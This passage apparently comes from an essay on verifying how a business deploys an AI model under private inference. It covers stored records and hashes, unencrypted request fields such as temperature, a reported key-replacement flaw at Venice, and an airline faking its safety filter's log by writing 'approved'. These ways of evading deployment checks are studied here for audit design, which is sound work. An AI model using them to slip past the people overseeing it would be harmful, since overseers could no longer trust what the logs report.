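The stored records would be most useful for the second clause. If the airline kept 90 days of records, the provider's software could search them after a complaint and return only the date the prompt changed and the number of requests affected. The airline controls the storage, so it could delete the relevant days before the search, but the provider could detect the deletion if it had kept hashes of the records.

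For Private Inference, OpenAI would also have to decide which fields to leave unencrypted. It presumably needs the model's name and the number of tokens to send a bill. If the temperature were also unencrypted, OpenAI could reject high values without reading the prompt. But anyone handling the request in transit could change an unprotected field. Venice, another private inference company, sent the key for encrypting answers in such a field. According to Miller, an insider could have replaced the key and read the answers, and four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, had missed the flaw. The software inside the TEE would therefore need a protected copy of the temperature to compare with the visible one.

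The airline's own filter remains the hardest part to check. The airline could store the filter's decisions in the same place as the model's answers, and the provider's software could count the answers without one. If a manager turned the filter off for an afternoon, the missing decisions would show up that evening. This would catch an honest mistake, but an airline that wanted to hide the gap could write "approved" beside every answer without running the filter.
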